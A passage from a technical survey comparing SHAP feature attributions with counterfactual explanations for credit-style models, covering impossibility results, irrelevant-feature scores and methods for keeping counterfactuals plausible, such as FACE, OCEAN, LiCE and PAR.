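A Shapley value depends on the baseline, much as the nearest counterfactual depends on the measure of distance. If the bank compares Ben with an approved applicant who has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 30% and 2 years in the job, the scores become −1/2 for income, −1/2 for the debt ratio and 0 for years. If the baseline applicant instead has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 15% and 8 years in the job, income gets 0 and the other two features get −1/2 each. The first applicant was approved through leaf 4 and the second through leaf 3. The original baseline applicant would have qualified by either route, which is why all three features received negative scores. SHAP usually averages such comparisons over many baseline cases drawn from the training data.

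*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that routine choices about how to record a feature, such as replacing an exact age with an age range, can change SHAP's scores.

An attribution also contains no target values. Suppose two banks look only at income, and one refuses everyone with an income of at most 37 while the other refuses everyone with an income of at most 49. Against a baseline income of 50, Ben's income scores −1 at both banks, although he needs just over £1,000 more at the first and just over £13,000 more at the second. A counterfactual would give him those figures. However, it would leave out features he doesn't have to change, while an attribution covers every feature.

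### Weights do not explain decisions

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that importance weights are the wrong tool for explaining decisions. They extend Martens and Provost's word-removal method to other kinds of data, defining a counterfactual explanation as a minimal set of features whose removal changes the decision. "Removing" a numerical feature can mean replacing it with the average. An applicant can learn from such an explanation that her loan request was too large, but not the largest amount that would have been approved. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

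Their first objection is that a model's score differs from the decision based on it. In their example, a system acts if a score is at least 1, and the score is *F*₁ + *F*₂ + 10*F*₁*F*₃ + 10*F*₂*F*₃, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the largest Shapley value but can never affect the decision, because with or without it, the score is at least 1 if either of the other features is present and 0 if both are absent.

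Fernández-Loría and colleagues' second objection is that Shapley values don't show how the features combine, even when they are computed for the decision itself, as in the Ben example. They give three scoring rules for which the Shapley values of the decision are identical.

| Score | Shapley values for the decision | Smallest removals that change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| *F*₁ + *F*₂ + 10*F*₁*F*₃ + 10*F*₂*F*₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | *F*₁ and *F*₂ together |
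| *F*₁*F*₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | *F*₁ alone, or *F*₂ alone |
| *F*₁ + *F*₂ − 2*F*₁*F*₂ − *F*₁*F*₃ − *F*₂*F*₃ + 3*F*₁*F*₂*F*₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | any one of the three |

In the last rule, removing the third feature reverses the decision, yet the feature's weight is zero. Its contribution is positive in some orderings and negative in others, and these average to zero.

#### Three case studies

These rules are artificial, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for the same effects in real data. In their first case study, they trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a bank that refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 20%. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature for all four refused loans they show. Two of these loans had similar SHAP weights overall, but one had 6 counterfactual explanations and the other had 15. The only explanation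 they shared was that the amount was too large. The applicant with 6 explanations had asked for $28,000, while the average was $11,878. This applicant's income and credit history were both below average, and raising both to the average would also have got the loan approved.

They then considered only the loan amount and income of the applicant who had 15 explanations. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either was enough for approval. When they lowered the bank's risk limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but SHAP still gave each a weight of 0.5.

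The second study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 Americans to predict who was over 50, so that an imaginary company could send them advertising. The model wrongly picked out a 34-year-old who had liked 64 of the 10,822 pages in the data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran SHAP five times to find the three pages that mattered most, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared every time. Getting a consistent top three took eight times as many samples, and 21 seconds instead of 3. Their own method took a tenth of a second to find that removing either McCartney's page or Elvis Presley's page alone would have spared this person the advertisement. SHAP's instability comes from sampling, so it is a problem with approximating Shapley values for many features rather than with the Shapley value itself.

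In the third study, a charity chose which households to write to by multiplying the predicted probability that a household would give by the predicted amount. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of the amount, which suggests that it counted against sending a letter. But this feature appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of why the charity sent one. An indicator for whether the household included a male veteran had one of the largest weights but appeared in none of the six.

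The case studies show that the problem occurs outside invented formulas, but they cover only a handful of selected decisions, so they cannot show how often it occurs. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say their criticism does not condemn SHAP, which was never meant to explain decisions. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that LIME and SHAP explain a numerical score and do not provide a counterfactual.

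### What attributions reveal about nearby cases

A positive attribution does not reliably show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero does not reliably show that the feature makes no difference, though people often read them this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attributions that are complete and linear, as SHAP's are. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output for the baseline. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

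Suppose a model uses only income, and it gives Ana a score of 0.4 and the baseline applicants an average score of 0.6. By completeness, the attribution to income must be −0.2. The model might give people who earn slightly more than Ana either higher or lower scores than hers. The attribution is the same in both cases as long as the baseline average stays at 0.6, and the baseline applicants may earn far more or far less than she does. Ana therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a small pay rise would help her.

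The general theorem treats this as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature near this instance" and "the output falls". A user who sees only the attribution has to choose between them. A coin flip is right 50% of the time under either hypothesis, while always choosing "rises" is right 100% of the time under one and 0% under the other. In both cases the two rates add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

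The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the instance and that some baseline cases lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any given way near the instance and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but ordinary decision trees do not, because their output is constant within each leaf. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the loan tree or a random forest.

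The guarantee also concerns the worst case. A user who knew the model was linear, for example, could work out its behaviour exactly from the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. When the models were a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, LIME and the plain slope of the output sometimes did much better, probably because both depend only on the model's behavior near the instance. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

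Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model's output, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs. A search for counterfactuals also tests altered inputs, so its results do not depend on how the model treats distant baseline cases.

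*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

### Necessary and sufficient features

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses counterfactuals to test attributions. It calls a feature's value *necessary* for a prediction if changing that feature alone can change the prediction, and *sufficient* if the prediction stays the same however the other features change. Ana's income is necessary for her refusal but not sufficient, since she could have got the loan with less debt and more years in her job. Ben's debt ratio is sufficient but not necessary, yet the two features have the same Shapley value, −2/3.

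Few features in realistic models are perfectly necessary or perfectly sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues measured how nearly features met each condition. For necessity, they let a program change only one highly ranked feature and counted how often it found a valid counterfactual. For sufficiency, they held that feature constant, let the program change all the others, and measured how much its success rate fell. They took the rankings from LIME and SHAP. To search for counterfactuals, they used the method of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, which looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another. They tested 200 instances from each of three datasets: census incomes, Lending Club loans and German credit records.

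On the German credit data, the necessity of each of the top three features was at most 50%, and often below 30%. When the program could change only the other 17 features, it almost always found a counterfactual. Sufficiency was near zero on the German credit and census data, because the program could nearly always find a counterfactual without changing the top feature. The Lending Club data was a partial exception, because changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. That feature was nearly always the grade that the company assigns to each loan. Sufficiency on this data was still below 20% when DiCE searched for the counterfactuals.

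These results are less damaging to attributions than they look. Changing 17 features is naturally more likely to change a prediction than changing one, and very few features could keep a prediction the same however all the others changed. Changing a higher-ranked feature was also generally more likely to change the prediction. But the results do refute the stronger belief that the top-ranked feature is the one to change.

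A small example from the same paper shows that a feature with a low weight can still reverse a prediction. A model predicts 1 if 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5. Both features are 1, so the total is 0.55. LIME and SHAP rank *x*₁ far above *x*₂, but the total is only just above the threshold, so lowering either *x*₂ to 0.49 or *x*₁ to 0.88 changes the prediction.

#### Turning one kind into the other

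Mothilal and colleagues also derived attributions from counterfactuals. Their program generates several counterfactuals for an instance and scores each feature by the share of them in which it changes. If it finds one counterfactual for each of Ben's contrastive reasons, {income, debt ratio} and {debt ratio, years in job}, his debt ratio scores 1 and the other two features score 0.5. The Shapley values give the same ranking, and a score of 1 means that every counterfactual found changes the debt ratio. For Ana, whose contrastive reasons are {income} and {debt ratio, years in job}, all three features score 0.5, so the scores don't show that changing income alone is enough to change the prediction.

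On real data, the two kinds of score can differ greatly. For 98% of the instances in the German credit data, the top two features according to DiCE's counterfactuals were the ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. The correlation between the DiCE scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and sometimes negative. Part of the gap arises because DiCE is designed to vary different features. Wachter and colleagues' method isn't, and its scores were closer to those of LIME and SHAP.

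Attributions also differ from each other. Mothilal and colleagues explained a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. LIME ranked the patient's main complaints highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and DiCE ranked the triage information highest. An analyst who used only one method would form an idea of the model that depended heavily on which one it was.

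Feature attributions can also guide the search for counterfactuals. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Ramon and colleagues that uses LIME or SHAP weights to decide which features to remove first. A misleading weight slows the search but can't produce a false explanation, because the program still checks each candidate against the model.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

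A sharp dispute about Shapley values concerns small decision trees, for which a program can compute them exactly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no sufficient reason. Such a feature therefore belongs to no contrastive reason either, so it is not part of any minimal change that alters the prediction.

One example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It predicts 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The instance has 0 for all four, so the prediction is 0. Changing any one of the last three features changes the prediction to 1, while changing the first has no effect. The first feature is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value of 0.172 is the largest in absolute terms. The other three get −0.120 each.

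The arithmetic is correct. The baseline is the average output over all 16 possible inputs, 3 of which get a prediction of 1. All 3 are among the 8 inputs whose first feature is 0, so learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value is positive because of this rise. One could defend the positive sign as correctly showing that the first feature favours a prediction of 1, even though the actual prediction was 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the first feature plays no part in setting this prediction to 0 or in changing it.

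The disagreement is about what "importance" should mean. The score is right if importance means a feature's influence on the average output when the other features are unknown, but misleading if it means the feature's role in keeping or changing this particular prediction, which is what a refused applicant wants to know about.

The opposite error occurs when a feature that can change the prediction gets a Shapley value of 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a regression tree with two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the tree predicts 1. If the first is 0, the tree predicts −0.5 or 1.5, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. When both features are 1, only changing the first can alter the prediction. Yet the first gets a Shapley value of 0, because its two possible effects cancel out in the average, while the second gets 0.25.

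To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked the 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features that don't always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. But each function has 16 inputs, and it is counted even if the problem occurs for only one of them. As a share of all inputs, their figures come to about 10% and 0.16%. Functions drawn from a complete list also may not resemble the models that banks train.

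#### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues trace the fault to *v*(*S*), the average output when only the features in *S* are known. They replace it and keep the rest of Shapley's formula. Their *v*(*S*) is 1 if the applicant's values for the features in *S* guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, the first feature scores 0 and the other three score 1/3 each.

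They also prove that the scores are the same if *v*(*S*) is 1 whenever changing the features in *S* can alter the prediction. The corrected attribution therefore summarizes the possible counterfactuals, with more weight on features that can reverse the prediction when changed with few or no others.

Ben's corrected scores are 2/3 for his debt ratio and 1/6 for each of the other features, and Ana's are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others. These match the earlier scores except for the sign. The correction keeps irrelevant features out of the ranking, but it doesn't answer Fernández-Loría and colleagues' objection, because Ben still can't tell that changing his debt ratio alone would fail.

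Létoffé and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are NP-hard to compute for some types of model that have a fast exact method for ordinary Shapley values. They also tried a repair that needs less computation, which runs the existing SHAP software on whether the prediction stays the same instead of on the model's numerical output. On six small trees with more than two classes, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the repaired version did so for none. The repair doesn't help with a model like the loan tree, which has only two possible predictions.

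Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 paper describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks only the sampled cases to see whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so a feature it treats as irrelevant may matter for a case outside the sample. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the highest ranks the most weight. They conclude that the two programs' results are essentially uncorrelated.

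Their own figures vary more than that. When they ranked SHAP's features by the absolute size of their scores, the average overlap was 0.84 and 0.69 for the two decision trees, between 0.08 and 0.43 for the three boosted models, and zero for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. So SHAP's rankings were close to the corrected ones for single trees, where a person could also search the leaves, but far from them for the more complex models that people more often need explained.

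### What the nearest counterfactual leaves out

Ben's nearest counterfactual changes his income and debt ratio but not his years in the job. More years and less debt together would also have got him the loan, but from the nearest counterfactual he might reasonably assume that his years didn't affect the decision. The Shapley value of −1/6 for years at least shows that they had some effect.

Such omissions can hide serious problems, such as the racial bias that the white students' counterfactuals left out in the law-school example. In a model that adds up weighted features, a Shapley value computed against students of both races would give race a nonzero score for every student, however small the weight on race. Listing several counterfactuals, as Russell did, can also reveal the bias, but only if the list includes one that changes race.

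Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual search also requires someone to choose a different outcome before it can start. The manager of a bicycle-rental company may want to know why tomorrow's forecast is 2,000 below the average, without having another figure in mind. Shapley values divide this difference among temperature, season and the other features.

For the same reasons, attributions suit the early stages of debugging, when a developer doesn't yet know which feature to suspect. SHAP works with any model and scores every feature in the same units, so a developer can average the scores over thousands of predictions and look for features that shouldn't rank near the top. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest using this ranking only to decide what to test, and the two-feature regression tree shows that a score of zero doesn't rule a feature out. If an applicant's postcode ranks surprisingly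 high, the developer can change only the postcode in a sample of applications and count how many decisions change.

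## Keeping counterfactuals plausible

A program that looks for the nearest valid counterfactual stops as soon as the prediction changes, so its answer lies just across the boundary between the two predictions, where there may be few real cases. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that models tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a boundary. A refused borrower might make the suggested changes and then default on the loan, which the model approved with hardly any data on people in her new position.

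Trees are prone to suggesting implausible counterfactuals because only the split points on the path to a leaf limit its region. Suppose one leaf of a bank's tree approves anyone with a low debt ratio and more than 20 years in the job, and the path to it doesn't test age. Every past applicant in that leaf may have been over 40, but its region also includes 19-year-olds with 25 years in the job. The leaf-by-leaf search makes this worse by changing each feature separately, so it can add 21 years of employment to a teenager's record without changing her age.

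In an ensemble, some of the boxes where leaves overlap contain no records. The votes there are a side effect of splits that separate records elsewhere. Parmentier and Vidal illustrate this with a random forest that classifies irises by sepal length and width. The forest's predictions were arbitrary where there were few flowers, and the nearest counterfactual for one flower was in such an area.

### Adversarial examples

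The same kind of search also produces adversarial examples, such as pictures subtly altered by following an image model's gradient. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning, since people understand a change in income but not a change in thousands of pixels.

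Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. He imagines a program that reads handwritten digits and never makes a mistake. It would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks much like the original 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. He concludes that a model must misclassify an adversarial example but need not misclassify a counterfactual. A lesser difference is that an attacker can use any input close enough to the original, while a counterfactual should be the closest input that changes the prediction. Otherwise it might include an unnecessary change, such as a change of gender, and the applicant would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her.

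In his loan example, an applicant can act on learning that a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan would have been enough. But claiming two more pets than she has could get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. In his dissertation, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2022), Freiesleben describes adversarial examples as counterfactuals that alter the prediction but not the underlying target, which here is whether she repays. The 19-year-old with 25 years in the job is a different kind of failure, because no such person exists and so there is no correct answer to compare the prediction with.

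Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worse for images. The training pictures fill a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest picture with another label is therefore probably unlike anything the model has seen. Tables have fewer features with simpler links between them, and the usual distance measures favour changing only a few features, but the problem can still arise. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive limits on how far apart the results can be and check them on several real datasets.

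Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One account is that they lie in regions of low probability, so a search that avoided those regions would avoid them too. Ilyas and colleagues, whom Freiesleben cites, argue instead that models pick up patterns that predict the outcome in the training data but people don't use. If they are right, staying close to the data won't always produce a counterfactual that makes sense to a person.

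### What "plausible" can mean

*Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) states that plausibility has no clear definition. The weakest version requires only that each value lie within the range found in the data. A 19-year-old with 25 years in the job meets this requirement, because each value appears elsewhere in the data.

A stricter version requires the combination of values to be common, which researchers express as a high density or likelihood. A related version requires only that the counterfactual not be an outlier. The difference matters because a rare combination may belong to a real, creditworthy applicant, and a rule that requires common combinations would steer her away from it.

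In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record and every point on the path gets the same prediction as the counterfactual. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such record. In one test on artificial data, a forest of three trees was 98% accurate and still had such a region.

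To find pockets, Laugel and colleagues draw a ball around an instance, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified record of the other class. They fill the ball with random points and form chains of neighbouring points that the model assigns to that other class. If a chain reaches no correctly classified record even when they widen the search, its points are unjustified. They ran this test on forests of 200 trees.

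| Data and model | Instances with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Artificial half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal defendants, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The 0.05% is probably a misprint. Laugel and colleagues then studied instances for which the share was at least 25%, including some irises, and even one such iris would have raised the average for that small dataset above 0.05%.

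They ran three search methods, including a version of LORE, on these vulnerable instances. The share of justified counterfactuals fell as low as 63% on the iris data. On the defendants' records it was between 94% and 98%, although pockets were most common there. A pocket near an instance therefore signals a risk of an unjustified counterfactual, but a search often doesn't land in the pocket. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods are more likely to avoid pockets if they go further from the instance to change fewer features or get a more confident prediction.

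A counterfactual can be justified without being plausible. In a single decision tree, each leaf region is a box without gaps and contains at least one training record of the class it predicts. Any counterfactual in the leaf therefore has a direct path to such a record, which makes it justified. Even the teenager with 25 years in the job is justified by a 50-year-old in the same leaf with the same employment history. Unjustified regions occur only in more complicated models, such as forests.

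In the last meaning, a plausible counterfactual must respect the logical and causal links between features. It shouldn't describe someone who is both unemployed and in a full-time job, and if it gives a person a degree, it must also make them older. Parmentier and Vidal's OCEAN accepts rules of the form "if this feature has this value, that one must have one of these", as well as linear relations between changes. Someone has to supply these rules, and a full causal model requires much more knowledge.

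A counterfactual can break a causal rule even if it is a real person's record. For example, a 40-year-old without a degree can't become a 25-year-old graduate, though such graduates exist. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, checked several methods against rules that an increase in one feature implies an increase in another. On German credit data, FACE, which returns only real records, broke the rules in 15% to 19% of cases.

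### Real cases and the paths between them

Laugel and colleagues conclude that using training records as counterfactuals seems necessary until something better exists. A correctly classified record is justified by definition, and its combination of values has occurred at least once. But the nearest such record can be far from the instance being explained, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found when they searched real records, and restrictions on which features may change soon rule out every record.

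Poyiadzi and colleagues' method, FACE, also returns a real record but asks whether there is a well-populated route to it. They give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant whom a bank tells to double his salary. Many people earn that much, but he may first need to improve his skills. FACE links every pair of training records that are less than a set distance apart and gives each link the weight

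*w* = −log *p*(midpoint) · *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where *d* is the length of the link and *p* is the estimated density halfway along it. The program then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a record that gets the desired prediction.

FACE can select a longer route if it runs through more common cases. Suppose one route has a length of 0.6 and runs through a density of 0.5, while another has a length of 0.4 and runs through a density of 0.05. Their weights are 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2, so FACE selects the longer route. The user can also delete links, such as those between people of different sexes, or require a confident prediction at the end of the route. Poyiadzi and colleagues required a predicted probability of at least 0.75 in their test on artificial data.

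The result depends heavily on the settings. In the same test, strict settings produced no counterfactual, moderate settings produced a good one, and loose settings produced a bad one. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears, but then the people with the fewest similar cases get the least plausible advice. The graph also takes a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a standard version of FACE whose memory use grows with the square of the number of records, so 30,000 records require 900 million entries. Its experiments therefore used only a fraction of the data, which leaves fewer records to choose from.

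Němeček and colleagues report that FACE found a valid counterfactual for only 28% of German credit instances, but this figure is probably misleading because their sample included applicants whom the model had already approved. When Sabu and colleagues tested only refused applicants, one version of FACE succeeded every time and the other in 99% of cases. However, only 37% to 40% of the resulting counterfactuals stayed within the limits on which features could change.

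More fundamentally, a chain of different people may not show how one person can change. Poyiadzi and colleagues left comparing FACE's suggestions with real changes to later work. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the idea further, weighting each small stretch of a continuous path by its likelihood under a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on one another. The path no longer has to step from record to record, but it still describes a population rather than one person's life.

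#### Generating new cases

An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses a case into a short code, and the second rebuilds the case from that code. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) uses an autoencoder in a method called C-CHVAE. The program makes small changes to the applicant's code, rebuilds a case from each changed code, and runs the rebuilt cases through the model until the prediction changes. These cases tend to resemble the data because the second network has learned to produce only such cases. The method also doesn't need a measure of distance between the original features.

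However, a small change to the code can alter many features at once. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of consumer credit records, Němeček and colleagues found that C-CHVAE changed 8.3 features on average. It also often fails to find a valid counterfactual. In Sabu and colleagues' test, it found one for 17% of people with an unfavourable prediction in the census data and 42% in the German credit data. Němeček and colleagues add that this kind of autoencoder gives only a lower limit on how likely a case is, and that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

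### Penalising outliers

DACE, the integer-programming method by Kanamori and colleagues, measures plausibility by the *local outlier factor*. In DACE's version, this is roughly the candidate's distance to the nearest record divided by that record's distance to its own nearest neighbour. If the distances are 3 and 1, the factor is 3, and the candidate is suspiciously isolated. If both are 3, the factor is 1, because all the records in that part of the data are far apart. DACE adds this factor to the distance it minimises, so it can choose a slightly larger change if that leads to a less isolated case.

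Comparing a record with its neighbours is fairer to people in sparse parts of the data than a fixed density limit. But the program has to compare records with one another, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of records. Němeček and colleagues also object that the factor depends on the size of the dataset.

Parmentier and Vidal's OCEAN uses an *isolation forest* instead, a set of trees that separate records by random splits. Outliers usually take fewer splits to isolate. If five people earn 42, 44, 45, 46 and 90 thousand, a random split between the lowest and highest incomes has a 44/48, or 92%, chance of falling between 46 and 90 and isolating the top earner. Isolating the person who earns 45 thousand always takes at least two splits. A record that ends at a shallow depth in most trees is therefore probably an outlier.

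This measure suits OCEAN because it is also based on trees. The program grows the isolation forest on records of the desired class and describes its splits as it does the model's. It then requires the counterfactual to reach a minimum average depth, which Parmentier and Vidal set to exclude the most isolated 10% of real cases. These constraints are all part of one integer program, so the result is the nearest counterfactual that meets the depth requirement.

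They ran OCEAN with and without this requirement on eight datasets. With it, all counterfactuals counted as plausible.

| Data | Plausible without the requirement | Average cost without it | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Credit card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Criminal defendants | 25% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
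| Phishing | 35% | 0.78 | 2.40 |
| Spam | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Students | 40% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

On the credit card data, none of the unconstrained counterfactuals passed the plausibility test, and plausible ones required changes almost 19 times as large. On the news and spam data, requiring plausibility affected neither the share that passed nor the size of the changes, probably because the changes were too small to make a typical case unusual. Search times roughly doubled but stayed below five seconds on average.

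Parmentier and Vidal deny that these figures show a trade-off, because a nearby but misleading target helps nobody and may cause further losses. Their argument is convincing if the applicant wants advice. If she wants to know why the bank refused her, the nearest counterfactual is still a true statement about the model, and one 19 times as far away may hide how close she was to approval. In an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues, people learning how a system worked also did better with the closest counterfactuals than with plausible ones. Implausible counterfactuals are also useful to developers because they show where the model behaves strangely.

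### Measuring likelihood

LiCE, a method by Němeček and colleagues, estimates how likely a whole combination of values is. It uses a *sum-product network*, which learns groups from the data, multiplies the probabilities of separate features within each group, and adds up the results, weighted by group size.

Suppose 60% of applicants are newcomers to the job market and 40% are established workers. Among newcomers, 10% earn more than 40 thousand and 20% have more than 5 years in the job. Among established workers, the figures are 70% and 80%. The likelihood of an income above 40 with at most 5 years in the job is

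0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.104

The probability with more than 5 years in the job is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.236. Ana's nearest counterfactual in the loan tree, with an income of 41 and 3 years in the job, is therefore of the less common kind. The network captures the link between income and years in the job even though it treats them as unrelated within each group.

To fit this calculation into the linear constraints of an integer program, LiCE uses logarithms, which turn products into sums. It replaces each sum over groups with its largest term, so the 0.104 above would become 0.056. Němeček and colleagues prove that the error at each sum is at most the logarithm of the number of terms, and in their tests the average error of the whole estimate was below 3%.

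LiCE was tested on neural networks. One version requires the counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median training record. The baseline is the same program without a likelihood requirement, which finds up to ten solutions and then picks the most likely one.

| Data | Distance without and with the requirement | Features changed without and with it | Found with it in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
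| Give Me Some Credit | 5.9 and 11.0 | 2.1 and 4.4 | 60% |
| Census income | 5.8 and 9.7 | 2.2 and 3.0 | 91% |
| German credit | 4.4 and 4.4 | 2.3 and 2.1 | 99% |

Requiring counterfactuals to be likely did not make them more distant on the German credit data, where OCEAN's requirement had increased the distance more than twelvefold. The two experiments used different models, distances and tests of plausibility, so neither shows how much plausibility adds to the distance in general. The median is also a demanding standard, since about half of the real people in the training data fall below it.

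On the same data, Němeček and colleagues compare counterfactuals for one refused applicant. C-CHVAE and FACE shortened the loan by a year or more, and DiCE doubled the amount she wanted to borrow, which seems unlikely to make a bank more willing to lend. LiCE kept both the amount and the duration and changed one other feature, while the other methods that aim at plausibility each changed at least five.

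#### Aiming for the most likely case

LiCE solves a new problem for each person, which Sabu and colleagues report took 17.7 seconds on the census data and over two minutes on Give Me Some Credit. Their method, PAR, trains a neural network once to propose counterfactuals, and the network then produces each one in a fraction of a second. During training, the network's score rises if its proposals are likely among accepted cases and unlikely among refused ones, and falls if they change too many features or fail to change the prediction. A short search then repairs invalid proposals and undoes unnecessary changes, which brings the total time to between 1.0 and 1.3 seconds.

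With this search, PAR found valid counterfactuals in 98% to 100% of cases on the three datasets. However, it changed 3.6 features on average for German credit applicants, while LiCE changed 1.2. One reason may be that PAR's network isn't given all of the applicant's details. It receives the features she can't change, a score for how typical she is of accepted cases, and a summary of the accepted cases nearest to her. Two applicants who match on these get the same first proposal, even if one earns much more than the other.

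Plausibility and validity are separate goals, as Sabu and colleagues showed by switching off parts of the training score. When they rewarded likelihood but not a changed prediction, 87% of the proposals were valid on the census data, but only 5% were on the German credit data. Moving an applicant towards the typical accepted case does not guarantee that the model being explained will accept her.

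Sabu and colleagues also report much better likelihood scores than LiCE's, but the two are not comparable. PAR sorts every number into bands and scores the result with its own sum-product network, whereas the other methods are scored with a network for the original numbers. The choice of units alone can produce a large gap. An income in one of ten equally full bands has a probability of 0.1 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.3. If the network instead used a density of 0.00003 per pound, the same income would have a negative log-likelihood of about 10.4.

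### Marking one's own work

Even without a mismatch of this kind, a plausibility score is weak evidence if the method was built to maximise it. OCEAN's 100% follows from requiring every counterfactual to pass the isolation-forest test. The informative figures in that experiment are the costs and the results without this requirement. LiCE has the same problem because the same sum-product network guides its search and scores its results.

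Němeček and colleagues therefore created artificial data with known true probabilities. The network's estimates correlated strongly with these probabilities, which supports using the network as a measure. But the true probability of LiCE's counterfactuals was only comparable to that of other well-performing methods, so some of LiCE's lead on the real data may come from using this network to score the counterfactuals.

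de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, use separate judges for the search and the evaluation. P2CE extends an earlier method, MAPOCAM, which weighs several goals at once in the same way as MOC and returns a list of counterfactuals. P2CE adds an isolation forest that rejects outliers during the search. This gives better results than removing them at the end, because an outlier can keep a slightly larger but plausible change off the list. The forest can also judge a half-finished candidate by following both branches wherever a feature is still open. If every completion would be an outlier, P2CE drops the whole group.

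For the evaluation, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a stronger type of isolation forest on data that the search had not used, and set it to treat 5% of cases as outliers. The results below are for searches with three goals at once, on 50 people per dataset.

| Data and model | Outliers from P2CE | Outliers from MAPOCAM | Outliers from DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, boosted trees | 4% | 4% | 20% |
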